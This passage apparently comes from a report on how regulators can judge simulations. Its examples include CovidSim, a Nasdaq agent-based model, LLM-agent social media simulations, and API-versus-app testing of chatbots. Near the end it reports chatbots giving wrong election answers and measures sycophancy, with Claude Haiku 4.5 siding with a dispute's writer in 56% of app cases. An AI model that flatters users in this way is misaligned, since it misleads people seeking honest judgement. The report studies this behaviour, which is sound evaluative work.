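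Edeling and colleagues tested how much the predictions depended on the inputs. They counted 940 input parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccination, were not in use for COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial team, they varied 60 of them and found that the output was most sensitive to 19. They gave each of the 19 a range of plausible values and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

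Three inputs explained about half of the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before suspected cases isolated.

The researchers also measured how much the model magnified uncertainty:

magnification = (standard deviation ÷ mean, for predicted deaths) ÷ (standard deviation ÷ mean, for the inputs)

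The inputs had an average relative uncertainty of about 20%. The relative uncertainty in predicted deaths was about 61% in the scenario with stricter controls, roughly three times that of the inputs, and 39% in the looser scenario, roughly twice that of the inputs. In the looser scenario, a single run with the standard settings predicted that the UK would reach 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With other reasonable inputs, the model could reach that number in under 200 days.

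Report 9 gave a figure of 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The new runs averaged almost double that figure, and a few unlikely runs reached five or six times it. Even this wide range clearly fell short of the UK's actual deaths. The looser scenario came closer but still didn't capture them well, and in both scenarios the simulated epidemic started too slowly.

Edeling and colleagues reproduced the original results exactly, but only in one particular cloud computing environment. Exact reproduction is useful for verification, but the figure they reproduced was far lower than what happened.

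Their analysis also left out some uncertainty. In each scenario they fixed R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune, so R0 could not appear among the influential inputs, though it may well be one. In a different COVID-19 simulation, *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) ranked R0 first of four parameters for its effect on the peak infection rate, with more than twice the score of the second.

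Edeling and colleagues defend Report 9 by pointing out that it never claimed its settings would match deaths in the following months. Its main message was that the country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. The forecast of deaths under strict controls was too low, but that does not refute this message. The sensitivity analysis does not confirm it either, because both scenarios included all the main measures.

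### The Nasdaq simulation of penny price steps

In the late 1990s, US stock prices generally moved in steps of a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, planned to switch to decimal prices, which would allow steps of one cent. CIO Insight's *Case Study* recounts that Nasdaq worked with the company BiosGroup for nearly three years on a simulation of Nasdaq's exchange, partly to find out what effect the smaller steps would have.

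Outkin's *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (2012) describes a model that Outkin helped build. The model has a single stock and two kinds of agent. Investors receive an imprecise signal of the stock's true value and decide whether to trade. Market makers are dealers who quote prices at which they will buy and sell. Some of them learn to set profitable quotes. Others use a "parasitic" strategy of beating the best current price by the smallest possible step, so that they trade ahead of whoever offered it. This strategy costs much less when the smallest step is a cent than when it is larger.

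The builders had Nasdaq's audit records, which identify the market maker behind each trade. They used these records to match the market's overall statistics and the habits of individual dealers. They could reproduce some of those habits with a precision of 60–70%. Few outsiders who study a social media feed will have data this good.

Nasdaq switched to one-cent steps in March and April 2001. Outkin wrote in 2012 that the evidence supported the predictions overall, and in *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction* (Outkin, 2019) he counted five of the six as correct. Some of the predictions can be checked against other sources. *Securities Markets* (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, covers the years before and after the change. PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch* (2001) summarises the exchange's own study, and *One size fits all*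 (Verousis, Perotti and Sermpinis, 2017) reviews the later research.

| Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|
| Prices will reflect the stock's value less well | Outkin cites indirect evidence in favour; Verousis and colleagues conclude that smaller steps improve this process |
| Trading volume will rise, by perhaps 15% to 600% | Up 1% at first; the daily average was about 10% higher in 2001 than in 2000, and 3% higher in 2004 |
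| Parasitic strategies may become more effective | An SEC staff member told GAO that trading ahead of others' orders had increased |
| Market makers will change strategy suddenly | Outkin reports clear support |
| Gaps between buying and selling prices may cluster more at certain values | Nasdaq's study found clustering of quoted prices |
| Effects on investors' wealth may be ambiguous | Outkin reports that some types of investor did not benefit |

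The volume forecast was wrong even though its range was very wide. Falling share prices may have reduced trading at the time, but a forecast for a real market has to account for such conditions. The price prediction, which Outkin lists first, conflicts with later research. The wealth prediction was almost certain to come true.

The prediction about parasitic strategies held up well, but GAO notes that a prominent academic had predicted the same problem in 1997, reasoning that smaller steps would make it cheaper to get ahead of other people's orders. Sudden changes of strategy had also appeared in the data that year, when Nasdaq reduced its steps from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth. The average gap between the best buying and selling prices for Nasdaq stocks in GAO's sample fell by 68%, from about 17 cents to 5. Small investors probably noticed this change most, but none of the six predictions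 covered it.

Real traders could also do things that the program's agents could not. GAO found that large investors adapted by splitting their orders into small pieces and using alternative trading venues. Outkin acknowledges this problem, and lists unforeseen strategies and moves to a "different game" among the ways people defeat predictions. People who make videos for a living would presumably be just as inventive if a platform changed its ranking.

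The SEC responded sensibly to the uncertainty by ordering the exchanges to report on the effects of decimal prices 60 days after the full changeover (*Concept Release*). In 2016 it went further and ran an experiment with larger price steps. *U.S. Tick Size Pilot* (2018) describes how about 1,200 smaller stocks moved to five-cent steps while roughly 1,400 others stayed at one cent. The control group let researchers separate the effect of the larger steps from other changes in the market, which they could not do with the simulation or the 2001 figures.

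### What the standard remedies can show

Modellers have developed several ways to make agent-based models more trustworthy. One is the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), a standard set of headings for describing a model. Under these headings, the modeller states the model's purpose, the agents and their properties, the order of events, the design principles, the starting conditions, the outside data and the detailed rules.

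A full description lets another team rewrite the program from scratch. This is valuable because Larooij and Törnberg report that researchers could almost never replicate earlier agent-based models, and that some published findings turned out to be software bugs. The description also shows readers what the modeller assumed. Anyone who read the exposure model's formula would see that the fall to 5% comes directly from the assumption that sharing is proportional to exposure.

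But a description can follow the protocol and still leave out too much for anyone to rebuild the model. In Outkin's description of the Nasdaq model, the entry for input data consists of the words "Audit trail data", and the entry for design concepts is mostly about programming in Java. Outkin refers readers to a book for the details, but even a complete description couldn't show that the model's rules are true.

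A second remedy is to require the model to match several patterns, preferably including both individual behaviour and the behaviour of the whole system. Each new pattern can rule out some mechanisms that fitted the others. The Nasdaq model reproduced individual dealers' strategies, the clustering of prices and the frequency of extreme price changes, but its volume forecast was still wrong. An extra pattern only helps if the competing mechanisms predict different results for it, and the two models of harmful sharing predict the same results for heavily and lightly exposed users.

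Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs a model's result depends on. The simplest version changes one input at a time. *DEpiABS* (2026), which describes a new epidemic simulator, used this method among others to support the claim that the model's mechanisms are realistic. I think this is weak evidence of realism, because a modeller who writes a rule making a virus more infectious should expect more infections.

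A global analysis changes all the inputs together and divides up the variation in the result. A common measure is the first-order Sobol index:

Sobol index of an input = variance in the result due to that input alone ÷ total variance

In CovidSim, the indices of the 19 inputs added up to a little under 80% in one scenario and about 90% in the other. The rest came from combinations of inputs, which a researcher who changed one input at a time would miss. The drawback of testing combinations is the number of runs required. Testing every combination of just three values for each of 19 inputs would take more than a billion runs. *VECMAtk* (2020) used a design that needed fewer runs but still planned 15,121 for six inputs of another COVID-19 simulator. Edeling and colleagues used only 3,000 per scenario because their method concentrated on the inputs that mattered most.

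The researcher also has to analyse the right result. The two models of sharing can be combined into one, with a parameter *w* for how much of the sharing depends on exposure:

sharing rate = 10% × [(1 − *w*) + *w* × (new exposure ÷ current exposure)]

This is the views model when *w* is 0 and the exposure model when *w* is 1. At current exposure, the sharing rate is 10% for any value of *w*, so an analysis of today's sharing would find that *w* has no effect, and calibration can't reveal its value. But the regulator needs to know *w*, because it alone determines where the rate falls between 5% and 10% after exposure is halved.

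Researchers can test an assumption by replacing one rule with another, as *Simulate, Reason, Decide* did in its COVID-19 simulation. When immunity wore off after 180 days instead of lasting forever, the peak rose by 22.3% and deaths rose by about 15,000. When most cases were severe instead of mild, the peak rose by only 8.1%, but deaths rose by about 31,000. Which assumption matters most therefore depends on the outcome being studied. These tests cover only the alternatives that someone has thought of.

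The strongest remedy is a known-answer test on data that the builders held back. That data should come from a period or group in which whatever the regulator wants to change did change. If the two researchers in the sharing example instead held back next month's figures, and the app changed nothing that month, both would predict 10% and pass. The control group that TikTok reportedly kept would therefore be much more useful than another year of ordinary records.

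A forecast can also be wrong because actual policies differed from those assumed in the model. CovidSim's predictions depended on when the government would introduce and lift restrictions, so some of the error may come from those assumptions and not from the rules for how the virus spreads. A fair test would run the model with the actual policies and then compare the predicted deaths with the recorded ones.

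### What a model can support without a forecast

Defenders of agent-based models often say that the models aren't meant to forecast. Larooij and Törnberg describe the argument that simple rules are an advantage because they show how a few assumptions about individuals can produce a complicated collective result. On this view, a model can be useful even if its numbers are wrong.

Writing down a model's rules can expose assumptions. If a platform tells a regulator that showing fewer harmful posts wouldn't reduce sharing because "people who want this content will find it", the platform is relying on the views model. A regulator who writes that model down can ask what evidence the platform has that *w* is close to zero.

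A model can also rule out an explanation, or at least show that it isn't the only one possible. In the 1990s, Nasdaq dealers were accused of collusion because the gaps between their buying and selling prices clustered at certain values. Outkin pointed out in a 2019 presentation that the same clustering appeared in the simulation, where no dealers colluded. The real dealers may still have colluded, but the clustering alone does not prove it. The small simulation behind the amplification paradox similarly showed that two sets of findings about YouTube need not contradict each other.

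To reject a mechanism altogether, a researcher has to show that it can't produce the observed pattern with any plausible settings. If the exposure model could reach 10% only when people shared half of the harmful posts they saw, and records showed that they shared far fewer, the regulator could discard the model.

Finally, models can put bounds on an outcome. If people's actual behavior falls between the two sharing models, halving exposure will leave sharing between 5% and 10%. A regulator who would order the change only if sharing fell below 4% can then decide against it without knowing which model is more accurate. But the bounds may be wrong if actual behavior falls outside the range of the models. For example, if people tend to share only after seeing the same message several times, sharing might fall by more than half, to below 5%.

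Bounds are particularly useful for comparing policies. Suppose good experiments show that warning people before they share a harmful post deters a fifth of them, whatever their reasons for sharing. The warning would reduce sharing to 8% in both models, while the effect of halving exposure might be anything from a large reduction to none. A cautious regulator could reasonably choose the warning. The vaccination study similarly compared strategies across a range of possible epidemics, and described its numbers as "indicative guides rather than predicted estimates". It also acknowledged that it could not capture uncertainty about the model's structure because it used only one model.

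A regulator can use a rule-based model to support the claim that a mechanism is possible, that a company's explanation isn't the only one, or that one policy does better than another under every mechanism considered. These claims can justify a request for information, a challenge to a platform's risk assessment or an order to run a trial. The model can't show that the mechanism operates on the real platform, how many users it affects or how much a redesign would help.

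However, the regulator can use the model to decide which records to request. In the sharing example, the most useful record is the sharing rate among randomly chosen users whose exposure the platform halved. If 6% of them share harmful posts, *w* is 0.8, and most of the sharing depends on what the feed shows.

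## Populations of language-model agents

The exposure model and the views model gave opposite advice because two researchers wrote different rules for why people share harmful posts. In a language-model simulation, nobody writes that rule. The program gives a large language model a description of a person and a post, prompts it to predict what the person would do, and carries out the predicted action. Simulated users can therefore react to a post's content, which a formula such as "0.5% × harmful posts seen" doesn't allow. But the model's predictions still depend on some assumption about why people share, and a regulator can't find that assumption by reading the code.

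### How a simulated platform works

A simulated platform usually has four parts. The *persona* is a short description of a user's traits, such as age, job and politics, which the program includes in its requests to the language model. The *memory* is a text record of what the user has recently seen and done, which the program also includes because the model retains nothing between requests. The *feed rule* selects and orders the posts the user sees. In the *action loop*, the program selects a user, combines the persona, memory and feed into a prompt, reads the model's reply (for example, "repost number 3"), updates the post counts and follower lists, and moves on to another user.

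Researchers design simulated users in different ways. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed each simulated user 40 real tweets per round. The language model chose all of the user's likes, comments, reposts and follows in a single reply, and its memory covered up to five recent rounds. A person scrolling through a feed may stop after six posts, but the model receives all 40 at once.

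### An attempt to repair social media

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used a simulated platform to test six popular proposals for improving political debate online. They based 500 users on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, giving them a realistic mix of ages, incomes, religions and party loyalties. A language model added jobs and hobbies. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a user at random, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether that user would write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. The user's feed contained five posts from accounts they followed and five popular posts from other accounts.

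The researchers ran this basic version five times and found three familiar problems. The first was political sorting, which they measured with the E–I (external–internal) index:

E–I index = (follows across party lines − follows within a party) ÷ all follows

The average was −0.84, which means that about 92% of follows stayed within a party. Attention was also very unequal, with the top 10% of users holding 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. In one of the five runs, the correlation was 0.01.

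| Change to the platform | Main result |
|---|---|
| Show posts from unfollowed accounts newest first | The most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203, but partisan users gained influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | The most-followed user had 132 followers; no measurable effect on party sorting |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change |
| Favour posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning ("bridging") | Follows across party lines rose from about 8% to 13%, and partisans lost some of their advantage, but attention became slightly more concentrated |
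| Hide repost and follower counts | More reposting and following, but much the same network |
| Hide users' biographies | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg concluded that the problems may come from the basic design of social media, and not mainly from ranking algorithms. Users repost what provokes them, reposts bring the original author new followers, and those followers see more posts like it.

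The results support this conclusion for party sorting but much less for inequality. The paper describes the basic platform as having no recommendation algorithm, yet half of the platform's feed consisted of posts chosen for their popularity. Removing that rule lowered the Gini coefficient for followers (0 if everyone has the same number, 1 if one user has them all) from 0.83 to 0.51, but hardly changed party sorting. Choosing posts by popularity therefore seems to have caused much of the inequality within the simulation.

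Bridging improved the average E–I index to −0.74, but one of the five basic runs had the same score without any intervention. The improvement in the average may be real, but scores varied enough between runs that a team running each version only once could easily have missed it.

These results apply to a real platform only if GPT-4o-mini responds to a changed feed as people do, which is a stricter requirement than producing familiar patterns under the old feed. Larooij and Törnberg found similar patterns when they repeated the basic simulation with two other language models, but they report the interventions only for GPT-4o-mini. The features they left out would also have to be unimportant. Their simulated users couldn't reply, unfollow anyone or leave out of boredom. They also built their networks under the new rule, while a real platform would apply it to an existing network.

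The effects Larooij and Törnberg measured are not necessarily upper bounds, although they treat them as such because they made each change more extreme than a company would. The four ranking changes affected only the five posts from unfollowed accounts, whereas a real platform could rerank the whole feed. Real people might also respond more strongly than GPT-4o-mini did. A company resisting an order to change its ranking might cite this study as evidence that such changes achieve little. The regulator could fairly reply that the study tested the changes on 500 simulated users, and that Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point for further research.

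### How researchers check their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg systematically reviewed how researchers validate simulations in which language-model agents interact to imitate human social behaviour. They searched a database of academic papers in March 2025, followed up the references, and kept 35 studies. Fourteen relied mainly on comparisons with well-known social patterns, 12 on judgements of whether the output seemed realistic, and 12 on comparisons with data from real people, with some studies counted more than once. Fifteen of the 35 used only subjective assessments. One person classified all the studies, so a second reader might have classified some differently.

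Sometimes the researchers judged realism themselves, and sometimes they used online workers or another language model. Their approval is weak evidence because untrained people are bad at distinguishing machine-written text from human writing, and language models tend to favour their own output. Statistical comparisons often find differences that the judges missed. For example, simulated users write at greater length than real users and are more polite and articulate.

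For many purposes, validation should test how simulated users behave rather than how realistic their text is. A simulated user might write a convincing complaint about immigration and still repost ten times as often as a real person with the same views. A regulator who wants to know the effect of a ranking rule needs evidence of how sharing changes with exposure. Larooij and Törnberg similarly ask researchers to validate the behaviour that the simulation is supposed to explain.

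Most of the 35 studies also relied on a single run. Cost is part of the reason. In the review's example, 100 agents interact ten times per step for 100 steps, which cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 with a more capable one. Testing ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs and would therefore cost $5,000 or $100,000. (The review gives the second figure as half a million dollars, apparently a slip.)

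A second review, *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), is more encouraging on this point. It examined 21 studies that were highly cited or came from leading AI conferences, and found that 20 had varied at least something to see whether the result held, though nine had done so only partially. Both reviews cover a small part of a fast-growing field. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone.

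### Too little variation between people

Language models learn to predict likely text, so they tend to give typical answers. Wu and colleagues call the result an "average persona". *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from a game in which two players each choose a number from 11 to 20. Each player receives that many points, plus 20 more for choosing exactly one less than the opponent. The language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied much more, with a median of 17.

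*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that its simulated people's responses varied 20 to 300 times less than real people's. Researchers often don't check for this. Of the 14 studies in Wu and colleagues' review that compared their results with some evidence about people, all looked at the average, but only nine looked at the variation, and most of those nine found too little.

Threshold models, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced in 1978, show how much variation between individuals can affect a collective result. In a group of 100 people, one might share a rumour unprompted, another after one other person has, another after two, and so on up to 99. The first person's share prompts the second, the second's prompts the third, and eventually all 100 share it. If a simulation replaces them with 100 copies of the average person, who waits until about 50 others have shared,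 nobody shares the rumour, even though the simulation has the right average.

Researchers can also remove variation without meaning to. Li, Wertz and colleagues began with 15,000 simulated users and dropped the 1,165 who never liked, commented, reposted or followed. Real platforms have many such users. If the five groups began with about 3,000 users each, the comparison group, which saw the unmodified feed, lost around 550, while each group that saw extra news lost between 120 and 175. Dropping more inactive users from the comparison group makes it look more active than it was, so the study probably understates how much the extra news increased engagement.

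### Prompts and model versions

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether trivial choices affect a simulation. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. The researchers repeated each condition 30 times. Every persona included an instruction to think strategically and maximise the agent's own score, written as a paragraph in some personas and as a bulleted list in others.

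Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often when their persona was written as a list. The drop was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only about 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. A team that tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format made little difference. When Ye and colleagues changed how the prompt displayed the history of the game, however, GPT-5.2's behaviour hardly changed.

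A new version of a model can behave differently. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were unusually forgiving in repeated games, while Llama 3 was more exploitative. If a regulator relies on a simulation that runs on a company's hosted model, the company may withdraw that version within a year, and then nobody can repeat the result.

### Schedules, starting networks and the order of posts

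In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) argue that a simulation's result may depend mostly on the agents' surroundings, including who acts when, what each agent sees and what information the agents start with. They also point out that many real policies work by changing such conditions. If a simulation consists only of agents talking to one another, the researcher may have no way to represent a new ranking rule except by telling the agents about it.

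Their argument is largely theoretical, but a second experiment by Ye and colleagues measured some of these effects. In this experiment, 100 agents with fixed opinions discussed AI regulation for 15 rounds. The three starting networks differed modestly in how often like-minded agents were connected, but this determined whether agents interacted mostly with opponents or mostly with allies. In the network with the fewest like-minded connections, 46% of interactions were between agents on the same side, compared with 54% in each of the other two.

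Ye and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in itself, since the structure of a real network matters too. But it means a researcher studying a particular platform needs that platform's network, which outsiders seldom have. Changing how often agents became active made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the worry about scheduling, although the experiment did not test the order in which agents act.

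The order of posts in the prompt may matter more. In the unmodified feeds of Li, Wertz and colleagues, 70% of all engagement went to the first three of the 40 posts. Users engaged with news 0.23 times per round when the researchers added two news posts at random positions, and 1.62 times, about seven times as often, when they placed the two posts first and third. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but language models separately tend to treat items differently depending on their position in a long prompt. The study can't separate the two effects. This is a serious problem for testing ranking rules, which work by changing the order of posts.

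### Recall of published findings

A language model may have been trained on the research that a simulation is supposed to reproduce. Larooij and Törnberg warn that if simulated partisans form echo chambers, the model may be repeating findings from papers about echo chambers. This would weaken the most common kind of check in their review, which compares a simulation's results with well-known social patterns, because those patterns are the most likely to appear in the training data.

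It is hard to prove that a language model remembered an answer rather than working it out. In one game, players each choose a number from 0 to 100 and try to match two-thirds of the average choice. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4's guesses clustered at 33, 50 and 66, as people's do, but included far fewer of the values in between. A player who expects an average of 50 will work out the answer 33, but 33 also appears in many descriptions of the game, so GPT-4 could have reached it either way. Wu and colleagues add that removing names and dates from a prompt may not prevent recall, because the model can often recognise the situation anyway.

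### The best evidence for simulated people

Anthis and colleagues accept most of these problems but consider them solvable. Their best evidence is a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. After adjustment for measurement error, the correlation between the predicted and actual average effects was 0.91. Anthis and colleagues describe this as predicting 91% of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83%. Members of the public scored 0.84, and experts did about as well as GPT-4 on the studies they forecast. Two versions of the older GPT-3 scored −0.09 and 0.25.

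Recall probably can't explain all of this. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a position paper critical of the method, acknowledges that GPT-4's predictions also correlate strongly with results that appeared after its training data ended.

Better personas can help with variation. Anthis and colleagues describe a project in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave a language model each person's transcript. The model predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Other proposed remedies include training models on social science data and asking them to forecast people's behaviour as an expert would, instead of playing a role.

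Anthis and colleagues think simulations are ready for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where mistakes do little harm. They expect wider uses as models improve, eventually including tests of policies that nobody could try on real people. Language models have become far more capable since GPT-4, so some of the older failures may no longer occur. However, more capable models don't necessarily imitate people better. Anthis and colleagues note that companies train models to be helpful and agreeable, which can make the models less like ordinary humans. GPT-5.2 is much newer than GPT-4, but a bulleted list still changed how it played.

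The Hewitt study's predictions were substantially less accurate for particular social groups than for the whole population. The experiments also measured how individuals responded to a message in a survey, so they did not show how people react to one another.

Li, Wertz and colleagues come closer to testing a change to a platform. They compared their extra-news simulation with a field experiment in which other researchers had nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. Because the two studies used different amounts of news, they calculated:

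effect per unit of exposure = rise in news as a share of engagement ÷ rise in news as a share of the feed

In the YouTube experiment, news rose by 11.99 percentage points in the feed and by 16.29 points in what people watched, a ratio of 1.36. The simulation's ratio was 1.33 with two extra news posts and 1.11 with four.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a much simpler replica would also have come fairly close to the human result. If a program likes posts at random and news rises from 5% to 15% of its feed, news will also rise from 5% to 15% of its likes, a ratio of 1. The ratio in the four-post simulation is closer to 1 than to the ratio for people on YouTube. The comparison also involved a different platform and behaviour, and it covered only the extra posts. Moving news to the top had by far the largest effect in the simulation, and Li, Wertz and colleagues know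 of no directly comparable human study of it.

### An evacuation plan for a graduation ceremony

Officials have used one simulation of this kind to change their procedures. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked with a university's emergency-preparedness team for 16 months. Their first prototype simulated 100 students who received a lockdown announcement and spread their own interpretations of it online, a scenario close to a regulator's interests. The officials cared about misinformation but doubted the simulation because they had no way to check it. One said that data from earlier emergencies was hard to obtain and that important conversations might happen in private channels.

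The researchers and officials therefore switched to simulating an evacuation of the university's graduation ceremony, held every year in a stadium where they could watch the crowd. The officials noticed that in early versions every agent walked at the same speed, which ignored people with disabilities, and that the students had no families. When the researchers attended the real ceremony, they saw that the worst congestion formed where students were looking for their relatives. The final version had about 13,000 agents, including families and volunteer coordinators, and matched the roughly 20 minutes that people normally took to leave.

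The team then used the simulation to compare emergency plans. Opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time needed to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%, while moving the coordinators made little difference. The officials adopted new guidance for coordinators and separate procedures for different kinds of emergency, and began reviewing whether opening the exit was feasible.

Li, Das and Shirado conclude that simulations using populations of language-model agents are most likely to be worth the effort when officials can observe a recurring baseline, have the power to change what the simulation tests, and can discuss the results in practical terms. They say the governance of online misinformation often lacks these conditions.

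The study shows that the officials found the simulation useful, but not that its predictions were right. The officials could check the predictions only against an ordinary departure, when nobody was afraid. A conventional rule-based program controlled how the agents walked, so the match with the 20-minute departure may be due more to the stadium's layout and those walking rules than to the language model. The researchers did not compare the simulation with a traditional evacuation model, which might have found the same exit. They also did not test whether the new procedures make an evacuation safer.

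Some of the benefit didn't depend on accurate predictions. The officials knew that graduates bring their families, but nobody mentioned this in the planning interviews. It came up when they saw a simulated stadium with no families in it.

### From average responses to collective results

Supporters and critics of the method agree on some points. Anthis and colleagues recommend it now for pilot and exploratory work, and *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild* also accepts simulations as a source of hypotheses and forecasts. Ye and colleagues would allow exploratory claims after modest checks but require the strictest checks for claims about policy. The strictest checks would include varying the prompts, the network and the language model. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* calls for shared benchmarks, open data and repeatable tests, and warns against using unvalidated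 simulators where the stakes are high.

The main disagreement is about what a good prediction of average responses implies. A model that can forecast how people react to 70 different messages, including some it has never seen, has presumably learned something general about human behaviour. A supporter can then argue that collective results are made of individual reactions, so simulating individuals accurately should eventually produce an accurate simulation of society. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing parts of a large simulation on real people when nobody can test the whole.

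One problem is that small errors can grow. Suppose that each share of a rumour leads to 0.90 further shares on average. The expected total from one initial share is:

total shares = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 10

Suppose each share of a post by real users leads to an average of 0.9 more, so that one initial share grows to a total of 10. If the simulated users are slightly too keen and each share leads to 0.95 more, the total is 20, so an error of less than 6% in the average response doubles the size of the cascade. Some collective results are less sensitive to such errors. Wu and colleagues cite a language-model version of Schelling's segregation model in which separate neighbourhoods formed even though the agents were fairly alike. But a researcher can't tell from the accuracy of the average responses which kind of result a simulation will produce. For this reason, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the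 Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues that researchers can't evaluate a language model separately from the mechanism that turns its replies into collective behaviour.

*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild* raises a further objection, that a realistic result might come from the model recalling research, from agents acting out their personas, or from interaction between them. All three explanations could fit the data equally well, much as the exposure and views models did. The paper therefore argues that researchers should state and test the assumptions that rule out the alternatives. One simple test would be to rerun the simulation with the agents unable to see one another's behaviour, since interaction did not cause the pattern if it still appears.

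I think the critics are right about collective results and untried changes to a platform. The evidence from survey experiments could help a regulator choose which of several warning labels to test first, because that choice depends on how individuals react to a short message. It gives little support to a forecast of how far harmful posts would spread under a new ranking rule, because that spread also depends on the network, the differences between users and how they react to one another.

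A successful prediction made in advance would give the critics the best reason to change their minds. Before a platform tried a new rule on randomly chosen communities, researchers would fix their prompts, run several language models and publish a forecast of a collective outcome, such as the concentration of attention or the spread of a rumour. The forecast would have to be more accurate than those of human experts, a conventional agent-based model and a program that clicks at random. Several such successes on different platforms would be hard to dismiss. In 2025 Anthis and colleagues had not yet seen anyone register a simulation's predictions in advance, and in November 2026 Li, Wertz and colleagues still described making predictions before running the human experiment as a future test.

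Supporters of these simulations should worry if they repeatedly fail the same test, especially if the language models predict individual responses well but get the direction of the collective effect wrong. They should also worry if newer models keep improving on survey experiments but not at predicting what happens when people influence one another. That would suggest that the remaining errors come from the simulated platform and its network, which a better language model would not fix.

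## Copies of chatbots and AI agents in test environments

Researchers can usually test the real language model behind a chatbot or an AI agent instead of imitating it, because companies sell access to it through an application programming interface (API), a connection that other firms' programs use. Researchers can send thousands of questions through the API automatically. Most evaluations of AI health advice work this way, according to *Challenges of Auditing* (2026). But the public uses a product built around the model, and the product may answer the same question differently because of the company's instructions or the user's earlier chats.

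### The election tests of January 2024

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the American outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, tested five models through their APIs with 26 questions that voters might ask. More than 40 election officials and AI experts took part. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that most raters judged the answer inaccurate in 51% of the 130 cases. GPT-4, for example, answered that people could wear a MAGA hat to vote in Texas, which state law forbids.

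A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because voters would use the Meta AI chatbot rather than Llama 2, the Meta model in the test. He said the chatbot had mostly referred people to official sources when Meta entered the same questions. Google also said its API might perform differently from its chatbot.

Proof News had acknowledged this limitation, but argued that voters may unknowingly encounter these models in apps that other developers build on the APIs. The two sides were again discussing different target quantities. The test was reasonable evidence about the models that developers access through the APIs, but much weaker evidence about Meta AI. Even an app built on Llama 2 might have had its own safeguards.

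Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes what happened when reporters put six of the questions to four consumer chatbots in March 2024. Meta AI linked to a government website every time, and Google's Gemini suggested a web search, so the objection held for those two products. ChatGPT and Claude got the Texas question right, but neither ever directed users to the voter information site that its maker had promised to recommend.

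These two rounds can't show how much difference the API made. The second round had only 24 answers, and its ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, while the first round used GPT-4. The companies had also received the questions a month earlier and could have corrected the answers.

### What can differ between the API and the app

A fair comparison sends the same questions to both at the same time and records everything that might differ.

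| Part of the product | How the API may differ from the app | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The app may switch between versions or update one silently | The identifier requested, the name the app displays, and the time of each answer |
| System instructions | The company's hidden text is missing unless the tester adds a substitute | The full text sent, and where it came from |
| Search and other tools | The app may search the web by itself | Which tools were on, and every source the answer cites |
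| Memory | The app may use earlier chats and saved preferences | The account's age, settings, subscription and past conversations |
| Filters and notices | The app may block an answer or add a warning | A screen recording as well as the text |
| Generation settings | The company chooses how random the answers are and how long the model reasons | Every setting sent, including defaults |
| Surrounding software | The app may store, shorten or discard parts of a long task | The software's version and its rules for what the model sees again |

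Testers can complete this record for the API, but they can't see much of what the app does. They can still measure the combined effect, because anyone can open an account with a chatbot:

validity gap = score through the API − score in the app

This is a rare case in which outsiders can calculate the gap directly, at least for questions they can safely ask in both places. The calculation assumes that the company doesn't recognise the testers and treat them differently.

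### Measuring the gap

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared API and website responses for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They sent identical questions from nine standard tests to the API and the website within seconds of each other, and repeated each question five times. They turned off memory and, where they could, web search.

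Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Individual gaps could be much larger, as in a test of flattery that uses people's accounts of their own disputes. Each account has a second version that reverses who was in the wrong, so a model that takes the writer's side both times is flattering the writer. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the writer's side both times in about 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the app, so a regulator who relied on the API would have underestimated the rate in the app by about half.

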